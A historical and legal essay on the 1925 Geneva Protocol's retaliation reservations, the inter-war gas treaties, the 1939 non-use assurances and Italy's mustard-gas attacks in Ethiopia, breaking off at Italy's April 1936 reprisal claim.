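# Retaliation reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol and the non-use of chemical weapons in the Second World War

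## Gas warfare and what the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned

The Geneva Protocol is a one-page treaty that forbids states to use poison gas or germs in war. Diplomats signed it on 17 June 1925, and 147 states had joined by June 2025. It does not stop states from researching, making or storing gas. France, the Soviet Union and Britain joined on condition that they could answer gas with gas, so the ban worked in practice as a promise not to use gas first. The major powers then fought the Second World War with large stocks of gas and did not use them against one another. Historians and lawyers still disagree about why. Some credit fear of retaliation, some credit a moral standard that the treaty helped to build, and some point to generals who disliked gas and had not prepared for it. The answer also matters for rules that would forbid a use of artificial intelligence but leave the underlying capability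 legal.

A *use ban* forbids using a weapon but not developing, making or keeping it, while a *possession ban* forbids all four. The Geneva Protocol is a use ban, which its negotiators settled on after trying for something else.

### Gas in the First World War

The French army fired tear-gas grenades in August 1914, and the German army fired irritant shells at the British that October and at the Russians in January 1915. None of these attacks had much effect (Faith 2016, *Gas Warfare*). That changed on 22 April 1915 near the Belgian town of Ypres, when German soldiers under the chemist Fritz Haber opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the cloud over the Allied trenches. The defenders had no protection, and several kilometres of the line collapsed, but the Germans failed to turn the gap into a victory. The British released chlorine at Loos in September.

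Chlorine and phosgene both damage the lungs, but phosgene, which the Germans first used at Ypres in December 1915, killed a larger share of its victims. A man gassed with phosgene could seem well for hours before fluid filled his lungs, according to the medical review *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*. Mustard gas, which the Germans introduced in July 1917, is an oily liquid that blisters skin, eyes and lungs. It stays on the ground and could injure men who touched it days after the shelling. It later became the main chemical agent in most powers' wartime stocks.

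Protection improved as new gases appeared. Soldiers began with damp cloths, and by 1916 the main armies were issuing respirators, some with charcoal filters. Mustard gas gave so much trouble because it attacked the skin, so a mask was not enough protection. Gas never broke the deadlock of the trenches as generals had hoped, though *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* records its use in essentially every large battle and a total output of more than 200,000 tons.

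*Trauma-toxicology*, another medical review, gives about 90,000 deaths and 1.3 million non-fatal casualties from gas. Some nine million soldiers died in the war, so gas caused roughly one death in a hundred. Faith warns that gas statistics are inherently inaccurate and finds dependable ones for only France, Germany, Britain and the United States, which together had 496,000 killed and wounded. Most of the larger total therefore rests on rough estimates for other armies.

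After the war, defenders of gas used casualty figures to argue that it was the humane weapon. British records listed 180,983 men as gassed, of whom 6,062 died, about 3 per cent, while an American magazine writer claimed in 1935 that bullets and shrapnel had killed 24 per cent of the Americans they hit. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, points out that the British count left out whole categories of gas casualties and that nobody yet had figures for long-term harm. Zanders also doubts that horror at gas was universal, arguing that by 1918 front-line soldiers had come to regard it as one nuisance among many, along with rain, rats and shelling. If that is right, the diplomats of the 1920s were not simply writing down a revulsion that everybody already felt.

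### The rules of 1899, 1919 and 1922

A treaty against gas shells existed before any army had a working gas shell. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, twenty-six governments codified the laws of war on land, including an old rule against poison and poisoned weapons, which the delegates adopted without discussion. They treated gas separately and argued over it at length. Zanders attributes this to a change in vocabulary. "Poison" had come to mean natural toxins and primitive warfare, while "asphyxiating gases" were products of modern industry and so fell outside the older rule.

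The parties to the 1899 Hague declaration on gas agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, refused to sign, arguing that nobody had yet developed such shells and that gas might prove as humane as other weapons. Britain initially declined because the United States had, but joined later.

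The 1899 wording failed in the first year of the war. *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare* (Bunn, 1969) describes how belligerents got around it. The chlorine at Ypres came from cylinders, not projectiles. The French did fire projectiles, but they held that tear gas was neither asphyxiating nor deleterious. One German shell also scattered shrapnel, so the diffusion of gas was not its "sole object". Bunn adds that this last argument was not Germany's main justification, and armies that wanted gas might have found another excuse under a tighter text. Still, the drafters had limited the rule to one means of delivery and one purpose, and each limit gave belligerents an argument for using gas.

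The victors dropped both qualifications when they wrote the peace treaty with Germany at Versailles in 1919. Article 171 covered "asphyxiating, poisonous and other gases and all analogous liquids, materials or devices", regardless of how they were delivered. It also banned Germany from making or importing them, or the equipment for producing and storing them. Article 172 gave Germany three months to disclose how it had made its wartime chemicals. This was the first unqualified ban on possessing chemical weapons, but it applied only to the defeated powers, and the Allies kept their own gas programmes.

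Enforcement was weak from the start. Britain had wanted Germany to hand over all its chemical processes, and then sought the right to inspect its plants. President Woodrow Wilson suspected that the Europeans were after trade secrets, since German firms had a near-monopoly in dyes and drugs, and the final text left out the inspection terms. The Allies could never be certain they had learned everything, although the ban later hampered German preparations for gas warfare.

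The victors discussed a rule for themselves at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–1922, where the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan met to limit their fleets. In a memorandum of January 1922, a subcommittee of gas experts reported that nobody could prohibit or supervise research into new gases, and that nobody could restrict manufacture because several war gases had large and growing peacetime uses. They also thought no nation could risk an agreement that an unscrupulous enemy might break against an unprepared opponent. They concluded that states should outlaw gas attacks on cities but allow the use of gas against armed forces.

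The American delegation overruled them. Its advisory committee of prominent citizens called for the abolition of gas warfare, and former Secretary of State Elihu Root turned that advice into Article V of a treaty on submarines and gas. All five great powers signed in February 1922, but the treaty never came into force because France objected to the submarine provisions and did not ratify it. The gas clause survived as a text that all five had already accepted.

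### The Arms Traffic Conference of 1925

The League of Nations opened a conference in Geneva on 4 May 1925 to regulate the international arms trade. Forty-four delegations attended. On 7 May Theodore Burton, the congressman who led the American delegation, raised the issue of gas again by proposing that states ban the export of gases intended for war. In the same speech he acknowledged that it would be difficult to distinguish gases for war from gases for industry, and that countries that made no gas would be at a disadvantage against those that did.

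The second and most damaging objection was that an export ban would let states with large chemical industries go on filling gas shells while preventing other states from buying them. A state without such an industry would be unable to answer a gas attack unless it built its own plants, which would work against the League's aim of reducing armaments. The Brazilian delegate, Admiral de Souza e Silva, argued that fairness would require a further treaty on the private manufacture of arms. The objection also reflected the absence of the Soviet Union, which had declined to attend and would not be bound by any limit the conference set.

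The conference could not resolve the first objection, because toxic chemicals are *dual-use*, meaning that the same substance serves civilian industry and war. It could deal with hunting rifles by sorting firearms into lists. Lists did not work for chemicals, since dye works and shells used the same compounds and chemists kept finding new ones. The conference's military committee reported on 27 May that it was "practically impossible to discriminate" between civilian and military chemicals, and that an export ban would in any case not stop producing states from using what they made.

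The draft convention also raised a legal question. It allowed states to license exports of weapons whose use international law did not prohibit, so whether they could license gas exports depended on whether international law prohibited the use of gas. The legal committee could not agree. Hungary's delegate argued that the Versailles treaty had already outlawed gas for its signatories, while General de Marinis of Italy told the military committee that no rule of international law forbade it. De Marinis concluded that a ban on trade made sense only after all states had promised not to use gas.

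The military committee wanted to leave that promise to a later special conference. On 5 June the Swiss delegate, Colonel Lohner, objected that this amounted to no progress. Burton then suggested that the delegates sign the gas clause of the Washington treaty at once as a separate document, and indicated that President Calvin Coolidge would call a conference himself if this one failed to act. Almost every state that spoke agreed. Three days later General Kazimierz Sosnkowski of Poland, who feared Soviet germ weapons, persuaded the meeting to add bacteriological warfare. The final text was ready on 10 June.

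A ban on use was therefore the fallback. It did not require a line between industrial and military chlorine, because any chlorine fired at an enemy was clearly a weapon. It disarmed nobody, so it left no small state more exposed than before, and the wording already existed. But it also left every arsenal in place. In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a book chapter with the same title as the longer study, Zanders observes that the debates had shown only a worldwide ban on development and production could remove the threat for everybody, and the conference had no mandate to negotiate one. Such a ban came only with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

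In the argument over exports, the non-producing states complained that they would lose the means to reply to a gas attack. They assumed that a stock of gas was the protection against gas. The idea of retaliation was thus part of the debate before any government had attached a condition to the treaty.

The United States had pressed hardest for the Protocol but failed to ratify it. Bunn blames complacency. The Senate had approved the Washington treaty without a dissenting vote, so Secretary of State Frank Kellogg made little effort for the Protocol. Meanwhile, the army's Chemical Warfare Service rallied veterans' groups, chemists and the chemical industry against it, and its supporters withdrew it when they saw that they lacked the votes. Japan also signed the Protocol, but neither country ratified it until the 1970s.

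### What the text binds states to do

The *Geneva Protocol* (1925) opens by stating that world opinion has "justly condemned" the use in war of gases "and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices", and that treaties binding most of the world's powers already prohibit it. The second claim goes further than the record supports, because the conference's lawyers could not agree that such a prohibition existed.

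One sentence then does the work. In it the parties undertake four things:

- They "accept this prohibition", so far as an earlier treaty does not already bind them to it.
- They extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare".
- They agree to be bound "as between themselves".
- They are to follow "the terms of this declaration", which concern use in war and nothing else.

The third item matters most for what followed, because a government that ratified made its promise only to the other governments that had ratified. Zanders therefore reads the Protocol as a contract, and concludes that if one party uses gas against another, the victim may reply with gas. He also concludes that a party is not bound to refrain from using gas against a state that has not joined or, as the Protocol was understood at the time, against a people without a recognised state, such as the inhabitants of a colony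 or a rebel force.

Under the Protocol, a party could still legally research deadlier agents, build factories, fill shells and bombs, train troops to use them, sell them abroad, stockpile them without limit and plan in detail for a gas war. The Protocol set no penalties, and because it required neither inspections nor declarations of stocks, a party had no means under the treaty of learning what its neighbours held.

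Several governments made the contractual reading explicit by joining with a *reservation*, a statement that limits what a treaty obliges a state to do. A *retaliation reservation* to the Protocol ends the state's duty not to use gas once an enemy, or an enemy's ally, uses it. This reduces the ban to a *no-first-use* promise, under which the state agrees not to use gas first but remains free to use it in reply. A reply with the same type of weapon is *retaliation in kind*.

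Retaliation under a reservation differs from a *reprisal*, which is an otherwise unlawful act that the laws of war once allowed in answer to an enemy's breach, in order to make the enemy stop. A reprisal is no longer justified once the enemy returns to the rules. A state relying on its reservation need not aim to make the enemy stop, because its duty towards that enemy has lapsed.

*Deterrence* is restraint that comes from fear of the other side's reply. A *norm* is a shared standard of acceptable conduct, and it restrains people even where they expect no reply. Writers often call the norm against gas a taboo. The two can look identical from outside because both leave the shells in the depot. The difference matters when one side has gas and the other cannot retaliate. A government held back only by deterrence then has no reason to abstain, while one that accepts the norm still does. Enemies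 may also abstain without much fear or scruple if "no gas" serves as a *focal point*, a line so simple and obvious that they can settle on it without negotiating. A limit such as "only a little gas" or "gas against soldiers but not towns" would leave each side guessing what the other meant.

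## The French, Soviet and British reservations, 1926–1930

France was the first state to ratify the Geneva Protocol, in May 1926, and attached a statement with two clauses. The Soviet Union repeated both with small changes when it joined in April 1928, and so did Britain in April 1930. One, the *parties-only clause*, limits the duty not to use gas to wars against other members of the treaty. The other is the retaliation reservation. These clauses probably did less to turn the ban on gas into a promise not to use it first than commentators often claim, because the Protocol already left its members some room to retaliate. But the clauses made retaliation much easier to justify and allowed one country's gas attack to cancel duties between other countries.

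### The wording and the dates

Bunn printed the reservations from US State Department files. In the French version, the Protocol binds France only towards "States which have signed or ratified it" or later accede to it. The Protocol also automatically (*ipso facto*) ceases to bind France towards any enemy state "whose armed forces or whose allies" break the prohibitions. This does not require France to be the victim, give notice, or wait for anyone to confirm the violation.

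Under the Soviet reservations, the Protocol binds the Soviet Union only toward states that have "signed and ratified" or acceded, and an enemy's allies include those "de jure or in fact". Bunn considered whether that phrase might describe the breach instead of the allies, but two specialists in Soviet treaties had translated it as "formal or factual allies". He concluded that the Soviet text went no further than the French one. That conclusion seems a little hasty, since a court could read France's plain "allies" as treaty allies only, while the Soviet wording clearly includes a country that fights beside an enemy without a treaty. Britain's version refers to the armed forces of an enemy's allies. Britain also excluded India and any self-governing Dominion that belonged separately to the League of Nations and had not joined the Protocol for itself. India ratified on the same day as Britain,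 and Canada followed in May.

The French parties-only clause covers states that had "signed *or* ratified" the Protocol, so it seems to commit France to restraint towards countries such as Japan and the United States, which had signed but not ratified. The Protocol itself did not require this. Bunn guesses that France, as the first to ratify, meant it as a gesture to signatories it expected to ratify soon.

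The Dutch government's treaty database dates the French ratification to 10 May 1926, the Soviet to 5 April 1928 and the British to 9 April 1930. An American list of the parties gives the same Soviet and British dates but has 9 May for France. The difference does not matter, because the Protocol bound its parties only towards one another and France was the only party until Liberia acceded in 1927. The American list dates the Protocol's entry into force to 8 February 1928, when Venezuela became the second signatory to ratify.

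Many other governments copied the French model. Bunn's appendix contains nineteen reservations, all from states that had joined by 1938. Belgium and Romania adopted both clauses, Czechoslovakia adopted only the retaliation clause, and Spain accepted the Protocol "on condition of reciprocity". The Netherlands limited its retaliation reservation to gas, so an enemy's breach would not free it to use germ weapons. Meselson (1969), in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, counts forty-four parties by 1939, so more than half had no reservation, including Germany, Italy and Poland.

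### Motives, and the American failure to join

France did not explain its reservations in its statement. Bunn attributes the clause limiting its obligations to other parties to "an abundance of caution" and thinks the other clause was mainly meant to make clear that France could retaliate if attacked. According to Zanders, René Viviani, a French delegate to the League, argued in 1920 that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, and that this would be harder for gas than for guns. The Protocol, which France ratified six years later, did not ban manufacture, so a government that still shared Viviani's view had good reason to reserve the right to retaliate.

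The Soviet motive is harder to establish. The Soviet Union did not attend the 1925 conference, and its clauses follow the French ones without explanation. The Soviet government may have included the words "in fact" because it expected to face a loose coalition, as it had when foreign armies intervened in the Russian civil war, but this is a guess based only on that phrase.

Britain's reasons are better documented because members of Parliament kept asking about them. Hansard (1929), the official record of Parliament, shows that in February 1929 the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, repeated that Britain would not ratify unless all the other signatories were ready to do so. This condition let any one of them block British ratification. One member had proposed that Britain announce a ratification that would take effect automatically once the others had ratified, but Chamberlain saw no point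 in a further statement.

A Labour government took office that June and ratified ten months later, when many signatories had yet to do so. In July 1930 Hugh Dalton, the under-secretary for foreign affairs, named nineteen of them to the Commons, including Japan and the United States, according to Hansard's *Gas Protocol*. The parties-only clause probably made this change of policy easier. Chamberlain had refused to bind Britain while other states remained unbound, and under the clause Britain had no obligations to states that had not joined. The retaliation reservation covered states that joined and then violated the Protocol.

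Unlike France, the Soviet Union and Britain, the United States did not ratify the Protocol in this period. The Senate received it on 12 January 1926 and debated it that December. Senator James Wadsworth, chairman of the Military Affairs Committee, led the opposition, arguing that belligerents would break the treaty in wartime and that gas was more humane than many other weapons. *Legal Aspects of the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (Baxter and Buergenthal, 1970) quotes an exchange over tear gas. Senator James Reed asked whether it would not be kinder, in a war with some Central American country, to disable its soldiers temporarily than to blow them up. William Borah, who was managing the treaty on the floor, answered that men put to sleep would be ready to fight the next day unless somebody captured them. On 13 December Borah had the Protocol sent back to his Foreign Relations Committee without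 a vote, and it stayed there until President Harry Truman withdrew it in 1947.

France's retaliation reservation, by then seven months old, answered much of Wadsworth's objection. A state with that reservation could reply with gas at once if an enemy broke the treaty. But the reservation did not preserve the option of using gas first, which some senators wanted to keep.

### Whether the reservations created the no-first-use rule

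In the usual account, given in the treaty summary hosted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Protocol generally prohibits only first use because so many parties attached reservations. Zanders argues instead that the treaty was a contract that already let a victim retaliate, and that governments added reservations "to emphasise the points". Without relying on the reservations, the Harvard biologist Meselson inserts the word "first" before "use" in his summary of the ban and adds that the Protocol does not prohibit gas in reprisal.

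The parties-only clause plainly repeated a limit already in the Protocol. The text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) binds states "as between themselves" and ends by binding each power towards others "which have already deposited their ratifications". Even a state that ratified without any reservation therefore owed nothing to a state that had not ratified. Bunn doubts that the French parties-only clause was a true reservation, because it changed nothing.

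The right to answer an attacker is less clear-cut. Bunn relies on a general rule of treaty law that lets a party injured by a serious breach suspend its own obligations towards the violator. Baxter and Buergenthal cite the written version of this rule in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, completed in 1969. They treat the convention as highly authoritative, although it was not yet in force and did not apply retroactively. But Article 60 makes an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect the human person. If the gas ban is such a provision, which seems a natural reading, a victim cannot suspend it on this ground and must rely on either a reservation or the separate law of reprisals.

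The Dutch reservation is hard to reconcile with Zanders's argument. The Netherlands kept its freedom to reply with gas but not with germ weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative interprets this to mean that the Dutch could never use germ weapons against another party. If the protocol were purely a contract, that would be wrong, because any enemy breach would have released the Dutch from the entire treaty, with or without a reservation. The Dutch drafters seem to have believed that a duty without a reservation survived the other side's breach. If they were right, the reservations had legal effect.

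Even without a reservation, a state attacked with gas could have defended retaliating with gas under the contract reading of the Protocol, the rule on breach or the law of reprisals. Nobody in 1930 seriously expected its army to refrain from retaliating out of respect for the Protocol. A reservation meant that the state no longer had to rely on any of these arguments.

### What the retaliation reservation added

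The law of reprisals would have allowed a much narrower reply. Bunn quotes four rules from the lawyer William O'Brien. The enemy must have committed a breach. The victim must establish this conclusively and try every lawful means of making the enemy stop. The victim may use a normally forbidden weapon only if there is no reasonable hope that lawful means will work, and the response must be proportionate to the original offence.

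If an enemy battery fired mustard gas on one sector for one afternoon and its government then disowned the attack, O'Brien's rules would require the victim to protest first. If the shelling had stopped and looked unlikely to resume, the case for a reprisal would be weak, and even a justified reprisal should bear some relation to the scale of the attack. Under the French reservation, France would no longer have any duty under the Protocol towards that enemy. It could use gas the same evening on a different front and in larger quantities, and nothing in the text provides for the duty to revive when the enemy returns to the rules. Read literally, the French, Soviet and British reservations also removed the ban on germ weapons, because they suspended the whole Protocol. The Dutch wording avoided this.

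Bunn saw the release as less complete, holding in a footnote that the preliminary steps for a reprisal still apply after the reservation has suspended the Protocol's obligations. In a letter to Baxter, Frits Kalshoven (1971), a Dutch authority on the laws of war, welcomed Baxter and Buergenthal's agreement with his view of the difference between reciprocity and reprisals. Under reciprocity, a state owes a duty only while it receives the same in return. A state whose duty has lapsed does not breach it, so it has nothing to justify as a reprisal.

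Kalshoven's position fits the words "cease to be binding" better. Bunn's could still be right if customary law also prohibited gas, since a reservation to a treaty does not alter custom. Bunn argued that such a custom existed by 1969, but lawyers were still disputing it then, and the case for it in the 1930s was weaker. Even a state completely released from the Protocol would have remained bound by general rules that apply to any weapon. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *CBW and the Law of War* (1973) cites above all the immunity of civilians and the ban on causing unnecessary suffering.

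The clause releasing a state from the Protocol towards an enemy whose allies used gas went beyond anything in the general law. Bunn takes an example from the French lawyer Henri Meyrowitz. If Japan had used gas against China before France fell in 1940, France could have used gas against Germany, because Germany was Japan's ally. This would have applied even though Japan had not ratified the Protocol. Without the reservation, France would still have been barred from using gas against Germany, which had not used it. The example is slightly inaccurate, because Germany and Japan became formal military allies only in September 1940, three months after the French defeat. Britain was still fighting then, and under the literal wording of its reservation, Japanese use of gas in China from that point would have released it from its obligation to Germany.

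The clause made each member of a coalition answerable for the rest. Meyrowitz thought it deterred gas use, because a country exposed to gas would press a less exposed ally not to start. It could also spread a gas war quickly, since one reckless ally could remove the legal protection of all its partners. Bunn expected victims and their allies to threaten the violator's major allies whatever the treaty allowed, and thought the reservation simply matched how coalitions fight.

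### Parties that had made no reservation

Germany, Italy and Poland ratified without reservations. A literal reading would leave them at a disadvantage to states that had made them, since Britain could use gas against Germany after a gas attack by one of Germany's allies, but Germany would still be barred from using it against Britain after an attack by one of Britain's allies.

Bunn examines the case of Italy, which ratified on 3 April 1928, two days before the Soviet Union. Italy knew about the French reservation and accepted it by joining, but it could not have known about the Soviet one. Under the traditional rule, a reservation was a counter-offer, and a party that objected to it had no treaty relations with the reserving state. Bunn found no record of any objection and treats silence as consent, especially as Italy had already accepted nearly identical French terms. Germany was in the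 same position towards Britain, because it joined in April 1929, a year before the British reservation.

In Bunn's view, an accepted reservation works in both directions. He relies on a draft by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that prepared the Vienna Convention. Under that draft, a reservation changes the treaty equally for the reserving state and the other party in their dealings with each other. Baxter and Buergenthal cite the final version of this rule, Article 21 of the convention. Kalshoven agrees with them that the reservations made the Protocol's obligations reciprocal. On all three accounts, an unreserved party therefore has the same freedom against a reserving one, so Germany could treat its duty to Britain as ended if Britain or one of Britain's allies used gas.

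Two parties without reservations are in a different position, because neither has a reservation for the other to invoke. Bunn argues on practical grounds. In a war between alliances, he expects every member on both sides to behave as if the retaliation reservation applied to all, since states want equal duties and an alliance needs a common policy. That may be a fair prediction of conduct, but the text does not support it as law. Meyrowitz was more troubled that duties would differ from one pair of states to another. These lawyers were applying rules drafted in the 1960s to ratifications of the 1920s, although a government in 1939 would hardly have found reciprocity strange.

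### Who owed what in September 1939

The table applies these readings to eight powers and covers only the Protocol. Dates of joining come from the Dutch government's treaty database. "Both" means the parties-only clause and the retaliation reservation.

| State | Joined | Reservation | Owed the duty not to use gas to | What would end the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 9 April 1930 | Both | France, Soviet Union, Germany, Italy, Poland | Gas use by an enemy or an enemy's ally |
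| France | 10 May 1926 | Both | Britain, Soviet Union, Germany, Italy, Poland; on a literal reading, also Japan and the United States | Gas use by an enemy or an enemy's ally |
| Soviet Union | 5 April 1928 | Both | Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland | Gas use by an enemy or an enemy's ally, formal or informal |
| Germany | 25 April 1929 | None | Britain, France, Soviet Union, Italy, Poland | Towards Britain, France and the Soviet Union: gas use by that state or its allies. Towards Italy and Poland: gas use by that state |
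| Italy | 3 April 1928 | None | Britain, France, Soviet Union, Germany, Poland | Towards Britain, France and the Soviet Union: gas use by that state or its allies. Towards Germany and Poland: gas use by that state |
| Poland | 4 February 1929 | None | Britain, France, Soviet Union, Germany, Italy | Towards Britain, France and the Soviet Union: gas use by that state or its allies. Towards Germany and Italy: gas use by that state |
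| Japan | Signed only | None | Nobody | Not applicable |
| United States | Signed only | None | Nobody | Not applicable |

Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, and neither state had made a retaliation reservation. If German aircraft had dropped gas on Warsaw, Poland would have had to justify replying in kind as suspension of the Protocol for breach or as a reprisal. Britain and France, which entered the war on 3 September, would have been in a stronger legal position than Poland, because their reservations would have released them outright from their obligations to Germany. If Poland had attacked with gas, Germany could have claimed freedom to use gas on British and French troops who had used none.

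The Soviet invasion of eastern Poland on 17 September made the words "in fact" somewhat important. The Soviet Union and Germany had no formal alliance, but they were fighting the same enemy under an agreed plan. If Germany had gassed Polish troops, Poland could have argued that Germany was the Soviet Union's ally in fact, and that Poland was therefore no longer bound by the Protocol towards the Soviet Union. It would have been relying on a phrase that Moscow had written for its own protection.

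Japan and the United States had neither ratified nor acceded to the Protocol. In November 1938 a member of the Commons asked whether all the signatory powers regarded themselves as bound. According to Hansard's *Gas Warfare (Geneva Protocol)*, R. A. Butler, then under-secretary for foreign affairs, replied that the Protocol still bound every state that had ratified or acceded, which excluded Japan and the United States. Japan did have a limited obligation concerning gas shells under the Hague declaration of 1899, which the United States had refused to sign.

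States that stayed outside the Protocol weakened it less than they would have weakened an older treaty. Baxter and Buergenthal point out that the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare applied only if every belligerent was a party, so the rules could cease to apply to everyone when a single outsider entered a war. The Protocol had no such condition. When the United States, which was not a party, joined the war in 1941, Britain and Germany remained bound to each other as they had been in 1939.

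### The assurances of September 1939

On 3 September 1939 the British and French governments declared that they would abide by the Protocol, on the assumption that Germany did the same. The British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, sent Germany a note asking whether it would observe the terms. The answer came through the Swiss minister, because Switzerland looked after German interests in London once the embassy had closed. The House of Lords heard a translation on 14 September. According to Hansard's *War and Civilians*, Germany would observe the Protocol's prohibitions for the duration of the war but reserved "full liberty of action" if the enemy infringed them. Butler later told the Commons that the message had arrived on 9 September (Hansard, 1939), although in 1941 he dated the assurance to 8 September.

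Germany thus got by diplomatic note what France and Britain had obtained by reservation. Its wording has none of the limits of a reprisal. Germany did not promise to protest first, keep its response proportionate or stop when the enemy stopped, and it did not confine "full liberty of action" to gas. The note did not mention the enemy's allies, so it remained unclear whether a violation by Poland would free Germany to retaliate against Britain. In October, Butler presented the German condition as an ordinary understanding that Britain would observe the Protocol too (Hansard, 1939). The exchange is decent evidence for the contract reading, because Germany had made no reservation in 1929 yet assumed that a breach would free it from the Protocol, and the British government raised no objection in Parliament.

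Italy exchanged similar pledges with Britain, France and Germany, according to Bunn. Britain made Japan the same offer and got an evasive reply.

The condition depended on facts that each government would judge for itself. Within weeks, German officials were repeatedly alleging that Britain had supplied gas to Poland. On 25 October Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain called this an "impudent and transparent falsehood" and denied that Britain had ever supplied Poland with poison gas in any form (Hansard, 1939). The Labour member Arthur Henderson then asked whether the government thought the allegations were propaganda to justify the possible use of gas. The Protocol had set up no body that could investigate the charge.

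## Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia, 1935–1936

In December 1935 Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian troops, the first time one member of the Protocol had used gas against another. Italy had ratified in 1928, and Ethiopia joined only when an invasion was plainly coming, both without reservations. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart 2009), a paper for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, dates Ethiopia's accession to 20 September 1935. *Entgrenzte Kriegsgewalt*, by the Swiss historian Mattioli (2003), gives 18 September. *Proteste inascoltate* (Carnevale 2023), a study drawn from Italian, French and League archives, dates Emperor Haile Selassie's decision to ratify to 7 October, four days after the Italian army crossed the border. On any of these dates, the Protocol bound both countries by the time the first gas bombs fell.

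### Preparation and first use

Italy began planning to use gas a year before it did so. In a memorandum of 30 December 1934, Benito Mussolini set the invasion for October 1935 and asked for absolute superiority in artillery and gas. In January 1935 the air force tested spraying equipment for aircraft, but in March it chose a purpose-built bomb, the C.500.T. Each bomb weighed 280 kilograms and held 212 kilograms of mustard gas. A time fuse burst it about 250 metres above the ground, and the liquid fell as fine rain on a strip 500 to 800 metres long and 100 to 200 metres wide. Mattioli counts 4,600 bombs ordered and 3,300 shipped to East Africa.

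The air force had used mustard gas before, against rebels in Libya. In July 1930 Marshal Pietro Badoglio, then the colony's governor, ordered aircraft to drop 24 small mustard bombs on an oasis where rebels had taken refuge. On the contract reading, the Protocol did not cover the rebels, but it did cover Ethiopia, which was a party to it and a member of the League of Nations.

An American military attaché reported Italy's new bomb in March 1935, and British and French officials knew about Italian gas trials in Eritrea that summer. According to Carnevale, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, wanted the press to report Italian gas attacks as soon as war began, whether or not any had happened, to deter Italy from using gas. False reports appeared in October, but they did not deter Italy and probably made later, accurate reports easier to doubt.

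On 27 October Mussolini authorised General Rodolfo Graziani, who commanded the southern front, to use gas, but Graziani did not use it until 24 December. An Ethiopian counter-offensive in mid-December pushed one Italian division back 60 kilometres, and Badoglio, by then commander of the whole invasion, considered regrouping his forces on the Eritrean border. On 22 December his aircraft dropped mustard bombs on Ethiopian troops crossing the Takazze river, six days before Mussolini authorised him to use gas. Ethiopia's later charge file, published by UNWCC (2023), the archive of the United Nations War Crimes Commission, also dates the use of gas from 22 December.

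Ras Imru, who commanded the troops at the river, described the attack to an Italian journalist thirty years later. He remembered strange barrels bursting on the ground and in the water, and several hundred men crying out as blisters covered their bare feet, hands and faces. Men who had drunk from the river took hours to die. Most Ethiopian soldiers fought barefoot or in sandals, and few had masks. The government had ordered 3,000 masks from Japan, but they reached Djibouti after the war ended.

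Italian aircraft used mustard gas to close fords, passes and crossroads, and to protect the flanks of advancing columns. They also dropped it directly on troops and, especially in the south, on rivers, watering places and herds.

Historians disagree about whether aircraft also sprayed the gas. Haile Selassie told the League that groups of aircraft had drenched soldiers, cattle and fields from spray tanks, and Grip and Hart accept that Italy moved from bombs to spray tanks. Mattioli rejects this, noting that the Italian historian Angelo Del Boca, who once believed the Ethiopian accounts, had changed his mind by 2002. Italy's 1935 decision to abandon spraying in favour of the C.500.T bomb supports Mattioli. The bomb burst at 250 metres and released a fine rain, which could easily have looked like spraying from the ground.

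### Estimates of the gas used and the casualties

| Origin of the estimate | Bombs | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Italian military archives, in Mattioli | At least 972 C.500.T in the north by 29 March 1936 and 128 in the south by the end of April, plus several hundred smaller bombs in the south | About 300 tonnes |
| Secret Italian air staff report of 1953, in Carnevale | 1,020 C.500.T in the north; 267 small mustard and 271 phosgene bombs in the south | Not given |
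| Later historical research, in Carnevale | Not given | At least 350 tonnes |
| The historian Alberto Sbacchi, in Mattioli | About 1,600 C.500.T | 317 tons of mustard gas |
| US military intelligence, 1941, in Grip and Hart | 4,336 mustard and 540 arsenic-based bombs | Not given |

The American count is larger than the number of C.500.T bombs that Italy shipped, so unless it is wrong, it must include many small bombs. The tonnages are fairly close. Headway (1936), the journal of the League of Nations Union, a British campaigning body, reported from Suez Canal statistics that 259 tons of gas had passed through the canal by the end of February, which is consistent with the other tonnages. Even 350 tonnes is less than a five-hundredth of what the belligerents produced in the First World War.

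Some figures for single battles are less certain. According to Carnevale, the air force dropped more than 100 tonnes of mustard gas on the mountain of Amba Aradam in five days in February 1936. Mattioli counts 423 C.500.T bombs for the whole northern front that month, and these would have held about 90 tonnes. Both figures can be right only if smaller bombs made up the difference.

Casualty estimates vary much more. Del Boca put the deaths from gas bombing at several thousand by the end of April 1936, while Haile Selassie told the League that mustard gas had killed tens of thousands. A 1962 Soviet textbook, which Grip and Hart cite through an earlier SIPRI study, attributes 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to gas. The total of 50,000 is hard to reconcile with the Ethiopian government's post-war figure of 275,000 dead from all causes in the same campaign. Neither army kept reliable statistics,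 so all these numbers are informed guesses. Del Boca's estimate of deaths is probably the most reliable, since he interviewed participants on both sides and had become more cautious about Ethiopian claims.

### The claim that gas was a lawful reprisal

For months Italy avoided admitting that it was using gas. Mussolini kept the news out of the Italian press, and Grip and Hart report that Italian forces made some captured foreign medical staff sign statements denying that Italy had used gas. The government did not defend the attacks as reprisals until April 1936, when it could no longer plausibly deny them. Mussolini told Pompeo Aloisi, his delegate at Geneva, to describe them as a response to Ethiopian atrocities and to claim that the gas disabled men for only a few hours. A telegram to the League that month stated that the army could not "do otherwise than punish every inhuman atrocity".

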